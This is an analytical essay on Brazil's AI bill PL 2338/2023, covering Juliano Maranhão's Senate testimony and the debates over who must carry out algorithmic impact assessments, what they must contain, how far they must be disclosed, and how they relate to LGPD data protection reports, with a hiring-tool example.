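# Juliano Maranhão on algorithmic impact assessment in Brazil's AI bill

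## Maranhão's part in the bill and the assessment it requires

Brazil has no general law on artificial intelligence. The main proposal for one is PL 2338/2023, a bill that the Senate passed in December 2024 and sent to the Chamber of Deputies, the lower house of Congress. The bill would require an algorithmic impact assessment for every high-risk AI system, which is a documented analysis of the system's risks, benefits and safeguards. A system is high-risk if the bill lists or classifies its use as seriously affecting rights or safety, such as screening job applicants.

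Juliano Maranhão, a law professor at the University of São Paulo, belonged to the expert body that drafted the bill's original text and has since commented on the bill publicly. He directs two institutes, Legal Grounds and Lawgorithm, and is one of the directors of the International Association for Artificial Intelligence and Law. His slides for a talk at the Senate, *Estado, Direito e Regulação da Inteligência Artificial* (Maranhão, 2024), also list research posts with Germany's Alexander von Humboldt Foundation and with the AI centre that his university runs with IBM.

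Legal Grounds runs a Brazilian forum on responsible AI, which Maranhão described to senators on 17 October 2023 at the hearing transcribed in Senado Federal's *5ª Reunião da Comissão Temporária Interna sobre Inteligência Artificial no Brasil* (2023). He said its participants come from every sector of Brazilian industry and from the public sector, and that all of them use AI intensively. The forum keeps him in touch with the kind of organisations that would have to write many of the assessments.

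### From the Commission of Jurists to the Chamber

The Chamber passed an earlier and much more general AI bill, PL 21/2020, proposed by Deputy Eduardo Bismarck. When the bill reached the Senate, its president, Rodrigo Pacheco, set up a Commission of Jurists in 2022 to draft a fuller text. Ricardo Villas Bôas Cueva, a judge of the Superior Court of Justice, chaired the Commission, and the law professor Laura Schertel Mendes was its rapporteur. Fabricio da Mota Alves, another member, told the October 2023 hearing that the Commission had built on the Chamber's text and improved it. Pacheco introduced the result as PL 2338/2023 in May 2023. The Commission delivered its draft as a body, so individual clauses are not evidence of Maranhão's own views.

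A temporary Senate committee then took over the text, with Senator Eduardo Gomes as rapporteur. Its initial limit was 120 days, but it ran far longer. At the hearing of 2 July 2024, Rodrigo Badaró of the Brazilian bar association counted more than 26 public hearings and more than 120 speakers to date, according to the transcript in Senado Federal's *18ª Reunião da Comissão Temporária Interna sobre Inteligência Artificial no Brasil* (2024). The full Senate approved the bill on 10 December 2024.

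The bill has moved slowly in the Chamber, where it is before a special committee. The rapporteur, Aguinaldo Ribeiro, was still drafting a report when Speaker Hugo Motta ruled out an early vote, according to Correio do Povo's *Motta descarta votar regulamentação da IA nesta semana e condiciona a alinhamento*. Lins (2026), in *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*, reported on 9 June that Motta wanted an understanding with the Senate first. This has a practical reason, since any changes the Chamber makes to a Senate bill go back to the Senate.

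By July Congress had postponed the vote until after the October elections, as Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026) reported. On 1 October the Chamber was discussing the bill along with 37 other proposals attached to it, according to Senado Notícias' *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada* (2026). The bill was still in the Chamber on 5 November, after the elections, according to Caldero's *Brazil's AI Bill and News Copyright* (2026). There is no report of a Chamber vote on it as of early December 2026. The Rio Times' *Brazil's Lower House Passes Big Tech Bill* (2026), published on 4 December, covers a different bill, which could put Meta, Amazon, Apple, Alphabet and Microsoft under special antitrust rules and now goes to the Senate.

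### The steps the bill prescribes

Two kinds of organisation have duties under the bill. The developer builds an AI system or has it built, and the deployer puts it to use. The 2023 text calls the developer the supplier and the deployer the "operador", which became "aplicador" in the later text.

The process begins with a preliminary assessment, a shorter check that determines a system's risk class. The bill prohibits uses that carry excessive risk, which in the June 2024 version included autonomous weapons. High-risk uses are lawful but carry heavier duties, including the algorithmic impact assessment. All other uses face lighter rules.

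Even this first check has had opponents, some of whom likened it to prior censorship at a hearing on 1 July 2024. Paula Guedes, who spoke the next day for Coalizão Direitos na Rede, a coalition of digital rights groups, replied that the check only measures a system's degree of risk and does not in itself stop anyone from developing or using it. Her description is fair, since the bill's prohibitions come from its list of banned uses.

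Classification depends more on what a system is for than on how it works. At the October 2023 hearing, Bruno Bioni, a member of the Commission and founder of the organisation Data Privacy Brasil, gave the example of an AI technique that could be used to filter CVs or run a simple chatbot. Only the first use calls for a stricter duty of care, because it affects a person's access to work. Mendes contrasted a spam filter with facial recognition that can lead to an arrest. Bioni also stressed that the bill allows the list of high-risk uses to be revised, and that companies, civil society and academia have to take part in reclassification.

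A use removed from the high-risk list no longer automatically requires an assessment. In October 2023, Mendes mentioned credit scoring as a use that can carry more risk than others. By June 2024 it was no longer on the list, and Guedes asked the senators to put it back because access to credit affects whether people can exercise many other rights. Guedes also addressed how many systems would face the heavier duties, citing a European Commission study of the EU's AI Act that put the high-risk share at 5 to 15 percent. The Brazilian share could well differ because the lists are not the same.

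The bill requires an algorithmic impact assessment for high-risk systems. To explain the assessment's purpose, Bioni argued that writing a principle like non-discrimination into law would achieve nothing without rights and procedures to give it effect, such as explanation, transparency and impact assessments. The assessment is separate from the data protection impact report under the LGPD, Brazil's General Data Protection Law of 2018. Both regimes would involve the same institution, because the June 2024 text makes the ANPD, Brazil's data protection authority, the coordinator of AI regulation alongside sector regulators.

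The assessment needs updating over the system's life. In July 2024, Wagner Meira Júnior, a professor at the Federal University of Minas Gerais, pointed out that AI systems now appear in new versions daily or even more often, and that their users change too, so continuous assessment could prove costly, difficult and variable. The text then also required a ten-year guarantee from developers, and he asked which version it would cover. Jean Paul Neumann of Assespro, a federation of information technology companies, added that continuous assessment and monitoring could slow firms' response to market changes.

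### The testimonies of October 2023 and July 2024

Maranhão spoke at both of these hearings, and each time he talked mainly about investment.

All five speakers in October 2023 had sat on the Commission of Jurists. Just before Maranhão spoke, Gomes complained that critics of the Commission's text kept to generalities, and asked for specific points. Maranhão responded by discussing one such point, the implications of generative AI and foundation models for the bill. Foundation models are large general-purpose models, such as the one behind ChatGPT, which others can adapt to particular tasks.

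He considered two other subjects not crucial. One was who owns the copyright in AI-generated works, which he would leave to the courts before anyone legislated. The other was how to define the relations between suppliers, operators and users. This is close to the question of who should carry out an impact assessment, but he did not pursue it.

Maranhão was concerned about the market. He said that a large foundation model costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, and that a few such models now head a supply chain that other businesses depend on. He asked whether Brazil wants only to apply models that others have built, or to build models and infrastructure itself. He thought the country could lead in language models for Portuguese, and perhaps be important in those for Spanish and other Latin languages.

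Maranhão then described the dispute between supporters of the two bills. Those who preferred PL 21/2020 found PL 2338 too detailed and feared that its governance rules would hold back investment. Those who preferred PL 2338 answered that a bill that only states principles gives investors no legal certainty. Maranhão thought the bills should complement each other, and said neither contained specific rules to remove the institutional obstacles to investment in innovation.

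His proposals were concrete:

- Public bodies build their AI systems in-house because procurement rules are too rigid for made-to-order solutions. The law could give preference to more flexible forms of contract.
- The national fund for science and technology could pay for large projects: computing capacity, suitable databases and the training of specialists.
- The Diffuse Rights Fund, which collects money from cases of collective harm, could pay for AI applications that benefit consumers.
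- The law could encourage public-private partnerships and clear away limits on cooperation between public universities and industry. He called such cooperation one of the keys to industrial development in Germany.

He also wanted more support for small and medium-sized companies, and more rules like Article 38, which provides for regulatory sandboxes (trials of new systems under a regulator's supervision). He recalled that the Commission had discussed the subject and considered rules on it, but had left them out.

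Nine months later he put this more strongly. According to the Senado Federal transcript of July 2024, he said he had "insisted a lot" in the Commission on a chapter about promoting and investing in AI, without success. After the bill came out, many sectors made the same complaint, and the Senate's temporary committee added an article with eleven measures to stimulate innovation. The next version kept only three. By his account, little remained beyond sandboxes and support for small and medium-sized companies.

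Maranhão objected to the cut, but he had also been dissatisfied with the longer list because its eleven items were only guidelines. He wanted rules that apply directly, or at least a deadline for the executive to issue regulations. The new text also no longer directed money from the Diffuse Rights Fund to AI. He called this a step backwards, since the fund could have paid for systems that narrow the information gap between consumers and companies. He thought help for small firms mattered but would not win Brazil a place in a global market that depends on heavy investment. He said the country would need public money, partnerships and good data for that, and pointed to court and public health system records as training data for large models.

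Maranhão welcomed the rules on environmental protection and sustainability added in the new text, and he urged Brazil to press for the same in international forums. If clean energy became a worldwide requirement for AI, Brazil could supply it.

Maranhão does not set out a position on impact assessments in either testimony. In October 2023, Bioni raised the subject before Maranhão spoke, and Thiago Sombra, who spoke after him, described the assessment as the main place where the bill leaves room for a company's own judgement. The July 2024 record is a little less conclusive, because Maranhão joined by video on a bad connection and the transcript marks repeated losses of sound. His closest remark to the subject that day was that regulating AI has to include tools for promoting it, as well as restrictions and governance mechanisms for responsible use. He was asking for an addition to the governance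 rules and did not propose changing their design.

### The Senate seminar talk

Maranhão was more critical at an international seminar on democracy and new technologies, which the Senate also held in 2024. He began with three "vices" that regulation inherits from the modern state. Each is a habit of thought about what makes a rule binding. His slides are brief, so the reasoning that links his headings to his examples is partly inferred here.

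Maranhão lists sources of binding rules other than state intervention: new forms of contract in international markets, national or global certification schemes, international organisations, and the terms of use of digital platforms, some of which have oversight boards. Any of these can bind a company without a new statute. The first vice is to assume that conduct stops being optional because the state intervenes from outside.

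The second vice is to think that rules bind by imposing normative expectations. An expectation is normative when people keep it even after someone violates it, as they still expect drivers to stop at a red light after one driver runs it. Maranhão's example is two Supreme Court cases, ADPF 403 and ADI 5527, on whether judges may order WhatsApp blocked. Judges had done so when the company did not hand over users' messages, which its encryption prevents even the company from reading. His point is probably that a technology's design can determine what people are able to do, whatever a court expects of them.

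The third is to make conduct compulsory in the name of individual rights. Here he discusses the *New York Times*'s copyright suit against OpenAI and quotes a line calling independent journalism vital to democracy. He seems to mean that a publisher's copyright poorly represents the public's interest in journalism.

He then applies all this to AI, using PL 2338 as his example of the "traditional model". He describes the bill as imposing risk-management rules from outside on suppliers and operators in all sectors, under threat of sanctions and in the name of a list of rights of "affected persons". That description includes all three vices. The 2023 text uses the terms "suppliers and operators", so his target appears to be the version he had helped to draft. The impact assessment does not appear in the slides by name, but a duty to document risks and safeguards clearly belongs among the rules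 he has in mind.

Maranhão challenges the traditional model by asking what Brazil's strategy is for entering the AI market and how regulation can produce a real commitment to responsible risk management. On the first question, he repeats the answer he gave the senators, that rules should promote innovation and remove obstacles to investment and to public-private cooperation. On the second, he proposes a voluntary certification scheme that private bodies would run and the state would validate. Companies that qualified would carry a responsible-AI seal.

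He calls this package an "alternative or preparatory regulation" for the Brazilian market, and the difference matters for the impact assessment. Certification would either replace the bill's compulsory risk management or give companies time to learn the practice before the law required it. It is unclear from the slides which he prefers.

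## Who should carry out the assessment and what it should contain

Maranhão has made no known public statement about who should carry out an algorithmic impact assessment or what it should contain. His proposal for a responsible-AI seal comes closest, because a private certifier would need some way to check a company's risk management. He does not explain in his slides what the certifier would examine or whether an impact assessment would count as evidence. His description of the AI supply chain is more useful, although he gave it to support his case for investment rules.

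### Maranhão's description of the supply chain

Foundation models changed the structure of the AI market, Maranhão told the senators in October 2023. Companies used to develop specialised models independently of one another, and now they depend on each other in a chain. The Senado Federal transcript records three stages:

- **Infrastructure.** Some companies supply computing power and expert teams, and collect, store and prepare the data for training.
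- **Models.** Others develop foundation models or fine-tune them, which means training an existing model further for a particular field. His example was a large language model fine-tuned on legal documents.
- **Applications.** At the end of the chain, organisations use AI in-house or build specific products with it.

In July 2024 he added energy supply at the start, which made four stages.

Whether a use is high-risk usually depends on the last stage, where someone applies AI to a job application or a medical decision. But much of what determines the system's behaviour happens earlier, often in another company and another country. The organisation at the end of the chain therefore seems unable to describe the whole system in an impact assessment without help, though Maranhão did not draw this conclusion.

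It is harder to interpret his remark that the relations between suppliers, operators and users were not a crucial subject. He may have thought the Commission's definitions were good enough, or he may only have meant that investment mattered more. The second reading fits the rest of his testimony better, but we can't tell from either which party he would make responsible for the assessment.

### Who owes the assessment

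The Commission's draft required the supplier to make the preliminary assessment before putting a system on the market. *Avaliação de Impacto Algorítmico para a proteção dos direitos fundamentais* (Lemos, Buarque and colleagues, 2023), written for LAPIN, a research centre in Brasília, summarises the draft's rules. Because the supplier would judge whether its own product needed the longer assessment, the draft included some checks. The regulator could reclassify a system or order an impact assessment to inform an investigation. A supplier risked a penalty if its preliminary assessment was fraudulent, incomplete or untrue.

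The draft made "AI agents", a term that covers both suppliers and operators, responsible for the impact assessment itself, but it did not divide the work between them.

The version that senators debated in July 2024 also named both parties, by then called developers and deployers. Carlos Coninck Júnior, a lawyer for the trade union federation CUT, cited this as one of the bill's advances, according to the Senado Federal transcript of that hearing.

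Senator Mecias de Jesus, in *Emenda ao PL 2338/2023*, instead proposed requiring "suppliers and/or developers" to carry out the assessment whenever the preliminary assessment found a high risk. Deployers would have had no such duty. The "and/or" would also have left unclear who must act when one company develops a system and another supplies it.

The text the Senate approved still covers deployers, placing the duty on the developer or deployer that introduces a high-risk system or puts it into circulation on the market, taking account of each one's role in the chain. This is more precise than the 2023 wording, but it is unclear whether it covers an organisation that buys a finished tool and only uses it internally. A regulator could read "introduces" broadly enough to include such a buyer, or could apply the duty only to the seller.

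### The assessors, the contents and the method

Under the Commission's draft, a professional or team with the necessary technical, scientific and legal knowledge would carry out the assessment. They would also need functional independence, which presumably means freedom to reach conclusions that the product's managers might dislike. By July 2024, the required knowledge also included regulation.

An in-house team could meet these conditions. The draft left it to the regulator to decide when the assessors had to come from outside the supplier. Although the duty to assess also covered operators, this provision mentioned only the supplier, which suggests that the drafters expected the supplier to do most of the assessing.

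The draft was detailed about contents. An assessment had to record at least:

- the risks that were known or foreseeable during development, and those that one could reasonably expect from the system
- the system's benefits
- the likelihood of harmful consequences, including how many people they could affect
- the severity of those consequences and the effort needed to mitigate them
- the logic by which the system works
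- the tests and mitigation measures used to check for effects on rights, especially discrimination
- training and awareness work on the system's risks
- the risk that remains after mitigation, with a justification for accepting it and frequent quality tests
- what the public, and potential users in particular, will learn about the remaining risk.

If a harm would be irreversible or hard to reverse, the assessors had to consider even early, incomplete or speculative evidence of it. Under this demanding standard, a company could not leave out a serious risk merely because nobody had proved it yet.

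The method had four stages: preparation, understanding the risks, mitigating them and monitoring. Lemos and colleagues fit the eight steps of their own method into these four stages. Preparation covers describing the system in detail, checking that its purpose is lawful, and deciding whether outsiders should take part. The second stage is the risk analysis. Mitigation covers safeguards, whether the result is proportionate to the purpose, and whether enough risk remains to justify consulting a regulator. Documentation and publication correspond to monitoring.

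The Senate's final text has a much shorter minimum list. It requires the assessment to cover risks and benefits to fundamental rights, mitigation measures and their effectiveness, and it leaves further criteria to regulators. This makes the law easier to adapt, but companies will not know the full extent of the work until regulators publish their rules.

Both versions of the bill require the assessment to be updated. The Commission's version would have let the regulator decide how often, based on the system's life cycle and field of use. The text now before the Chamber requires an assessment before the system enters the market, and then a continuous process with updates throughout the system's life.

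### An example: screening job applicants

Suppose a Brazilian employer receives thousands of CVs and buys a tool that ranks them. A Brazilian software firm makes the tool, using a foreign company's foundation model. The employer is the tool's deployer and the software firm is its developer. The foreign company developed the model but may not know that anyone is using it for recruitment.

Each of them could complete a different part of the assessment:

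| Party | What it knows | What it could complete |
|---|---|---|
| Employer | The vacancies, the number of applicants, how recruiters use the ranking and how the company hired in the past | The number of people affected, the consequences of a wrong rejection, staff training and notices to applicants |
| Software firm | How the tool turns a CV into a score, what data it used for fine-tuning and what problems other customers have reported | The system's logic, test results, known risks and the safeguards in the tool |
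| Foreign model company | The model's training data, general tests, known weaknesses and coming versions | The general risks of the model, with little about recruitment in Brazil |

The tool might rank women below equally qualified men. At the October 2023 hearing, Mendes recalled a well-known case of this kind at Amazon, where a system had learned from a history of hiring men for certain jobs. In the Brazilian example, the cause could be the employer's old hiring records, the software firm's fine-tuning or the foreign model.

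The software firm could look for the problem by submitting pairs of CVs that differ only in the applicant's name. The employer could compare how many men and women reach the interview stage. These tests might reveal the problem but not its source, because neither company can inspect the foreign model's training data. The companies could still mitigate it. For instance, the employer might have recruiters read every rejected CV, but the software firm cannot promise this on the employer's behalf.

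The assessment would also go out of date easily. If the foreign company replaces its model, the software firm's earlier tests no longer apply to the product the employer is using. The employer may not learn of the change unless its contract requires notice.

The July 2024 version's separate rules for general-purpose systems could help with the missing information. Artur Romeu of Reporters Without Borders told senators that developers of such systems would have to show, through tests and analysis, that they had identified and reduced reasonably foreseeable risks to fundamental rights. The software firm could build on those results, but they would not cover its own tool. Meira still found it unclear how the bill would deal with technology that companies produce and operate abroad.

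### Developer, deployer or both

There is a good practical case for putting the duty on the developer. The developer can change the design when it finds a fault, and one technical assessment can serve hundreds of customers. A small employer that buys a screening tool is unlikely to have anyone who can test a language model.

But the developer does not control how customers use the product, and the risk depends largely on the use. Even within recruitment, an employer that reads every CV and uses the ranking only to decide which to read first creates less risk than one that automatically rejects the bottom half. If only the developer has a duty to assess the risk, the second employer has less reason to examine how it uses the ranking.

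Making the deployer solely responsible would have the opposite problem. The employer understands the vacancy and the applicants, but it would have to certify a system it cannot inspect. Many employers using the same tool would also repeat the technical work, probably by copying whatever the seller gave them.

A shared duty fits the example best. The software firm would write the technical part once, and each employer would add a part on its own use. Each company may assume the other has covered a risk, so someone has to combine the parts and sign the result. The employer is the natural choice for its own recruitment, provided that the software firm is required to give it the necessary information. Otherwise the employer would have to answer for facts it cannot obtain.

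Some speakers at the hearings supported the general idea of dividing responsibility. Marcos Ferrari of Conexis, which represents telecommunications companies, wanted the law to give developers and operators separate degrees of responsibility. Mendes insisted that the law always hold a person or organisation responsible, never the AI system itself.

Thiago Sombra suggested using watermarks and labels along the chain of developers to identify where one company's role ends and another's begins, an idea he had heard the legal scholar Frank Pasquale propose. Sombra thought this could help set the limits of liability. It could also help with an impact assessment by showing the employer which model and version its supplier is using. The employer would still need the test results, because a label would not show how well the model works.

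### In-house or outside assessors, and the cost

Sombra saw the assessment as a company's own judgement. This was part of his description of the bill as co-regulation, in which the law sets rights and parameters but leaves companies room to develop their technology.

Having the company do the assessment has considerable advantages. An outsider has to learn the system first, while in-house staff already know it and can reassess it whenever it changes. They may also find a problem early enough to redesign the product. Ferrari made a related argument for self-regulation, saying that his sector needs about four months to produce a code, while some agency rules take more than two years to be approved.

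In-house assessors work for the company that wants to sell the product they are judging. Functional independence reduces the pressure on them but does not remove it. Outside assessors have more distance, although they too may want to please a company that pays them. The Commission sensibly chose to allow in-house teams by default and require outsiders in cases that the regulator selects. A CV tool used by many large employers would warrant outside assessment more than a small firm's trial would. Critics of the text before the Chamber want it to make external audits compulsory.

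The industry objected to the expense. In July 2024, Jean Paul Neumann of Assespro said that assessment by qualified professionals could be costly and would require skills that not every company has. He said that hiring outside specialists would raise costs along the whole chain. He predicted that, for some systems, governance as a whole could cost much more than the AI project itself. Large companies could afford this, he said, but smaller ones might leave the market or avoid high-risk uses.

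Neumann also said that most models used in Brazil come from third-party developers and are mainly imported and open-source. He guessed that the share was above 90 percent. He wanted senators to remember this when they assigned responsibility, since Brazilian firms often build on models they did not make.

Paula Guedes answered the general complaint about cost at the same hearing. The European Commission study she cited on the number of high-risk systems also put their extra regulatory cost at almost nothing in sectors that already had such obligations, and at only 5 to 10 percent in others. She noted that the bill includes incentives for startups and small businesses.

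Bianca Berti of Transparência Brasil, which campaigns for open government, said more bluntly that methods for evaluating AI transparency, including her organisation's and LAPIN's, were far less difficult than some people claimed. She argued that if a developer can explain its technology to a buyer or investor, that developer can also explain it to the people affected.

Berti had evidence that public bodies often don't check their AI tools when they have no duty to. In 2020 Transparência Brasil surveyed AI tools in Brazilian public bodies, mostly federal. Nobody had considered possible biases during the development and use of 56 percent of the tools, and 47 percent had no measure of effectiveness. The survey is now old and covers government rather than private companies, but it gives reason to doubt that organisations will do this work unprompted.

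Neither side offered an estimate of the cost in Brazil. Neumann gave no figures to support the prediction, and Guedes relied on a European forecast for a different law. The replies also did not answer part of the third-party objection. A software firm that can explain its own scoring method still cannot explain training data that a foreign company has never shown it. Even if costs were lower, the firm would need a right to information from the model company, or at least permission to state clearly what it could not check.

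### Benefits, minimum procedures and participation

The Commission and the Senate both included benefits in the assessment. This makes sense because an assessor cannot judge whether a remaining risk is acceptable without knowing what people gain by accepting it. Lemos and colleagues also put benefits in the description of the system. They note that ECP, a Dutch platform that brings together government, business and civil society, gives benefits a separate step in its method.

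Maranhão might well agree, but his call for rules that promote AI was about the law as a whole, so citing him in support of this item would go too far.

Weighing benefits can also hide who bears the harm. In the recruitment example, the employer saves staff time while a wrongly rejected applicant loses a chance of work. If the assessors add these together, a discriminatory tool could look worthwhile simply because it is fast. They should record who receives each benefit and who faces each risk, and ask whether the employer could save the same time in a less harmful way.

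Bioni's argument for minimum procedures also applies to what the assessment should contain. Without a common minimum, one software firm might test its tool on thousands of CVs while another writes a page of assurances, and both could claim to have assessed the risk of discrimination. In October 2025, his organisation, Data Privacy Brasil (2025), still included procedures for impact assessments among the topics of its proposals.

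A long list of compulsory steps may lead companies to fill in every heading without thinking hard about any of them, and small firms will find the paperwork hardest. Meira also warned that concepts such as fairness and adequate explanation are subjective, and that what satisfies one user may not satisfy another. This is a reason to let the assessors choose the test, but not a good reason to let them skip testing for discrimination, which an employer can measure in its own results.

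Meira raised his point as a difficulty, but it is also an argument for consulting the people affected. Under the Commission's draft, the regulator could require an organisation to involve affected social groups, depending on the risk and the organisation's size. The 2023 bill also provided for public consultation, simplified if necessary, when a company updated its assessment. Critics of the text before the Chamber want stronger guarantees of participation.

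Lemos and colleagues would decide on participation before the risk analysis. They say the social effects of uses such as online content moderation and facial recognition can justify opening the assessment to outsiders. Recruitment is a good case for this too. Applicants could report that the tool misreads career breaks or informal work, and unions could explain how a ranking affects hiring in their sector. The software firm could consult both groups about the design, and a large employer could consult them again about its own use. For a small employer with a few vacancies, a short questionnaire to applicants and a way to contest a rejection might be enough.

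## Whether assessments should be public and how they relate to data protection reports

Maranhão has made no known public statement on whether organisations should publish their impact assessments, how far trade secrecy should protect them, or how they relate to the data protection impact report under the LGPD. At the July 2024 hearing, three other speakers raised trade secrets or intellectual property. He apparently did not, though the Senado Federal transcript has gaps.

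Maranhão has worked with the computer scientist Fabio Cozman on explaining automated decisions, a related subject that Brazil's data protection law, the LGPD, already covers. Article 20 lets people request a review of decisions that a computer makes alone using their personal data, and the organisation must explain its criteria on request, subject to trade secrecy. ANPD (2025) is a technical note that brings together the replies to the agency's consultation on AI, which included this right. There is no known reply from Maranhão's institute, Legal Grounds, and we would probably learn more from one about his view of the LGPD than of the bill. The bill's assessment also covers systems that use no personal data, and it examines the whole system, while an explanation deals with one person's result.

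### What the two texts make public

The bill treats the full assessment, its published conclusions and the entry in a public database separately.

The full assessment is for the regulator. Pacheco (2023), in *Projeto de Lei N° 2338, de 2023*, proposed that the competent authority receive it with the preliminary assessment. The text that the Senate approved in December 2024 requires the developer to share both documents with the authority for its sector. The ANPD has full regulatory powers over sectors without their own regulator, so it would presumably receive the documents in those cases.

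This rule does not mention the deployer. In the CV-screening example, the software firm would have to submit its assessment, but the employer might have to submit its own part only if a regulator asked for it. Neither text makes the full assessment public.

The conclusions are public in both texts. The 2023 text set a minimum for them:

- the system's purpose, the context of its use, and where and for how long it would operate
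- the measures against risk, and how much risk remained after them
- how affected groups took part, if they did.

The Senate's text has no such list and leaves the details to regulations. Until those exist, a company could argue that a paragraph calling the remaining risk acceptable is enough. The old minimum was short, but under it a job applicant could have learned what the tool was for and which risks still concerned its makers.

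Under both texts, the authority would run a publicly accessible database of high-risk AI containing the public documents from impact assessments. A journalist could look there instead of searching hundreds of company websites, but the database would not make public anything that was previously confidential. The Senate's text also allows databases for individual sectors if they use compatible formats.

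Public bodies have extra duties, which the Senate narrowed. The 2023 text required them to publish their preliminary assessments whatever the level of risk. It also required them to hold a public consultation and hearing before using a high-risk system, with information on the data, the general logic and the test results. The Senate's text requires publication only for high-risk systems, and its rules for public bodies no longer include the prior consultation and hearing.

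The Senate's text also makes the preliminary assessment voluntary for most organisations, as good practice. A public body might therefore argue that it has nothing to publish because it never made an assessment. A regulator could answer that a duty to publish the document implies a duty to write it, but the law would be better if it made that duty explicit.

### What trade secrecy covers

Both texts protect industrial and commercial secrets in the published conclusions and in the database, but neither defines these secrets. The duty to give the full assessment to the regulator has no such exception. The natural reading is that a company must show the regulator everything, and the regulator must keep the secrets confidential. The Senate's text is less clear about a preliminary assessment that a sector authority asks to see, because it adds a secrecy condition there.

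Secrecy also limits what information companies in the supply chain can get from each other. An employer may request what it needs for its assessment, but the software firm may withhold some of it as secret.

Separate rules cover explanations to individuals. Under the 2023 text, anyone affected by an AI system could ask for an explanation and receive it within 15 days, extendable by another 15. The explanation would include the data used, their source, the criteria and, where appropriate, the weight of each criterion. The article on explanations contained no exception for secrets. The Senate's text limits this right to high-risk systems, protects trade secrets and replaces the deadline with a reasonable period.

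An explanation of a single decision cannot replace a published assessment. A rejected applicant may learn from an accurate explanation that the tool gave her little credit for experience, but not that it does the same to most women who apply. Only tests across many applicants can show that, and those tests belong in the impact assessment.

### The case for disclosure

Bianca Berti of Transparência Brasil argued for disclosure at the July 2024 hearing, citing her organisation's 2020 survey of AI in government. Transparência Brasil conducted the survey with Northwestern University, using freedom-of-information requests and questionnaires.

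Berti warned that the 56 percent of tools that nobody had checked for bias could give different results for different groups and so lead to discriminatory decisions. She said nobody could know whether the 47 percent with no measure of effectiveness worked better than rolling a die.

These figures date from two years before ChatGPT came out, and Berti called them a snapshot of that time. They also depend on what public bodies reported about themselves. A tool that nobody checked for bias may still be fair. Berti gave senators the percentages without the number of tools, so it is hard to judge how much a few agencies affected the result.

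The difficulty of doing the survey is a better argument for disclosure than the percentages it produced. Berti said that repeating it in 2024 would have taken the same slow round of requests and questionnaires, because public bodies still did not organise or publish the information. A database would shift the work of gathering it from citizens to the organisations that already have it.

She thought the June 2024 draft's database was essential but too vague, and she wanted every entry to include:

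- the type of technology and its purpose
- the statistical model, such as a simple regression or a decision tree
- the input data and the results
- how far the result supports or determines a decision
- accuracy, precision and other tests of whether the tool works.

She wanted this for every government AI tool and, without overriding industrial secrecy, for at least the high-risk systems of private companies. The text the Senate approved five months later has neither the list of fields nor the wider coverage of government.

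Her argument about government is strong, because public money pays for the tools and people usually cannot choose a different welfare office or court. Berti added that disclosure would help agencies share tools and let the public check whether the spending produced results. She dismissed complaints about bureaucracy as an excuse for not answering to the public. That may be fair to some agencies, but it doesn't address the concern of a private company whose competitors can read the same database.

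### The case for confidentiality

At the same hearing, Wagner Meira Júnior noted that the draft added a reservation for intellectual property wherever it mentioned explainability, but left open what counts as intellectual property. Describing how a system works and weighs different factors reveals part of what its developer has built. He also saw a possible conflict with privacy, since understanding a system well enough to control its risks could expose personal data.

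Marcos Ferrari of Conexis asked that the law include respect for trade secrets among its general principles. He did not say which information his members needed to protect.

Edson Amaro Júnior, a professor of medicine at the University of São Paulo, spoke at a hearing the next day (Senado Federal, *19ª Reunião da Comissão Temporária Interna sobre Inteligência Artificial no Brasil*, 2024). Drawing on a British House of Commons publication, he said that a diverse and competitive market mattered more than whether code was open or closed. He thought that open algorithms often made no sense and that it was hard to balance intellectual property and transparency.

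Amaro also described systems whose steps nobody can trace, which he considered a particular problem in health care. Even under a duty to publish, the developer of such a system can't explain those steps, but it can still publish how often the system was wrong and for which patients.

Publishing an assessment could also show applicants exactly how a hiring tool scores CVs, so they could write theirs to suit it. A company that expects to publish its whole assessment may leave out its doubts, and then the regulator would learn less too.

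Most of these points are good reasons to keep the full assessment confidential, which both texts already do, but they are weaker reasons not to publish useful conclusions. Berti did not ask for source code, though her list does include input data. A software firm could reasonably object to naming every variable, but it could give broad categories such as qualifications and work history.

Test results deserve less protection. If a tool ranks women below equally qualified men, applicants and employers need to know, and disclosing that result gives competitors little to copy. A company that wants to keep such a result secret should have to justify this to the regulator, which has the full assessment and can check the claim. The regulations could require this without changing the Senate's text.

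### How the assessment compares with the LGPD report

The LGPD report describes how an organisation processes personal data, what risks this creates and what the organisation does about them. The 2023 text did not mention this report, but Article 27 of the Senate's text lets an organisation that has to prepare one carry out the algorithmic impact assessment together with it.

| | Algorithmic impact assessment in the Senate's text | Data protection impact report under the LGPD |
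|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A high-risk system, before it enters the market | Processing that may endanger civil liberties and fundamental rights; the ANPD can order a report |
| Responsible party | The developer or deployer, according to its role | The controller, who decides why and how to process the data |
| Subject | The system's effects on fundamental rights, with or without personal data | The processing of personal data |
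| Contents | Risks, benefits, mitigation and how well it works | Types of data, methods of collection and security, safeguards and mitigation |
| Recipient | The sector authority | The ANPD, when it asks |
| Publicity | Public conclusions and a database entry, subject to trade secrecy | No general duty to publish; the ANPD can ask public bodies to do so |

Algorithmic impact assessments and LGPD data protection reports overlap considerably because both deal with fundamental rights. An LGPD report can cover discrimination if it results from the use of personal data. The 2023 bill was even closer to data protection in that it let the regulator consider, when updating the high-risk list, how easily the data identified people and whether they expected confidentiality. The Senate's text includes neither criterion.

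The 2023 text calls the deployer the "operador", which can cause mistakes because the LGPD uses the same word for whoever processes data on the controller's behalf. With a hiring tool, the LGPD's "operador" would often be the software firm, and the employer would usually be the controller. The later term "aplicador" avoids this confusion, but a company still has to work out its role separately under each law.

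### A hiring tool and a traffic-control system

The hiring tool would probably need both documents, because it uses names, qualifications and employment records, and recruitment is on the bill's high-risk list. The employer would explain in the LGPD report which data it collects, how it protects them and what happens to the CVs of people it rejects. The employer and the software firm would examine in the impact assessment whether the ranking is fair and how a wrong rejection harms an applicant.

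Some work, such as a test for discrimination or a description of how CVs move through the system, would be relevant to both documents. But good data protection would not make the ranking fair. The employer could have a lawful reason to use every item of data, and could store the data securely and delete it on time, and the tool could still rank older applicants at the bottom.

A simpler tool might need only the LGPD report. Under the Senate's text, a system is not high-risk if it performs a narrow procedural task or does not influence the decision. Software that only converts CVs into a standard format might therefore not require the assessment, although it handles the same personal data and could leak it.

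Traffic control can produce the opposite result. Suppose a city uses AI to time its traffic lights, with sensors under the road that count vehicles but don't identify them. The system processes no personal data, so there is nothing for an LGPD report to describe. But the system could still cause collisions, delay ambulances or give older pedestrians too little time to cross.

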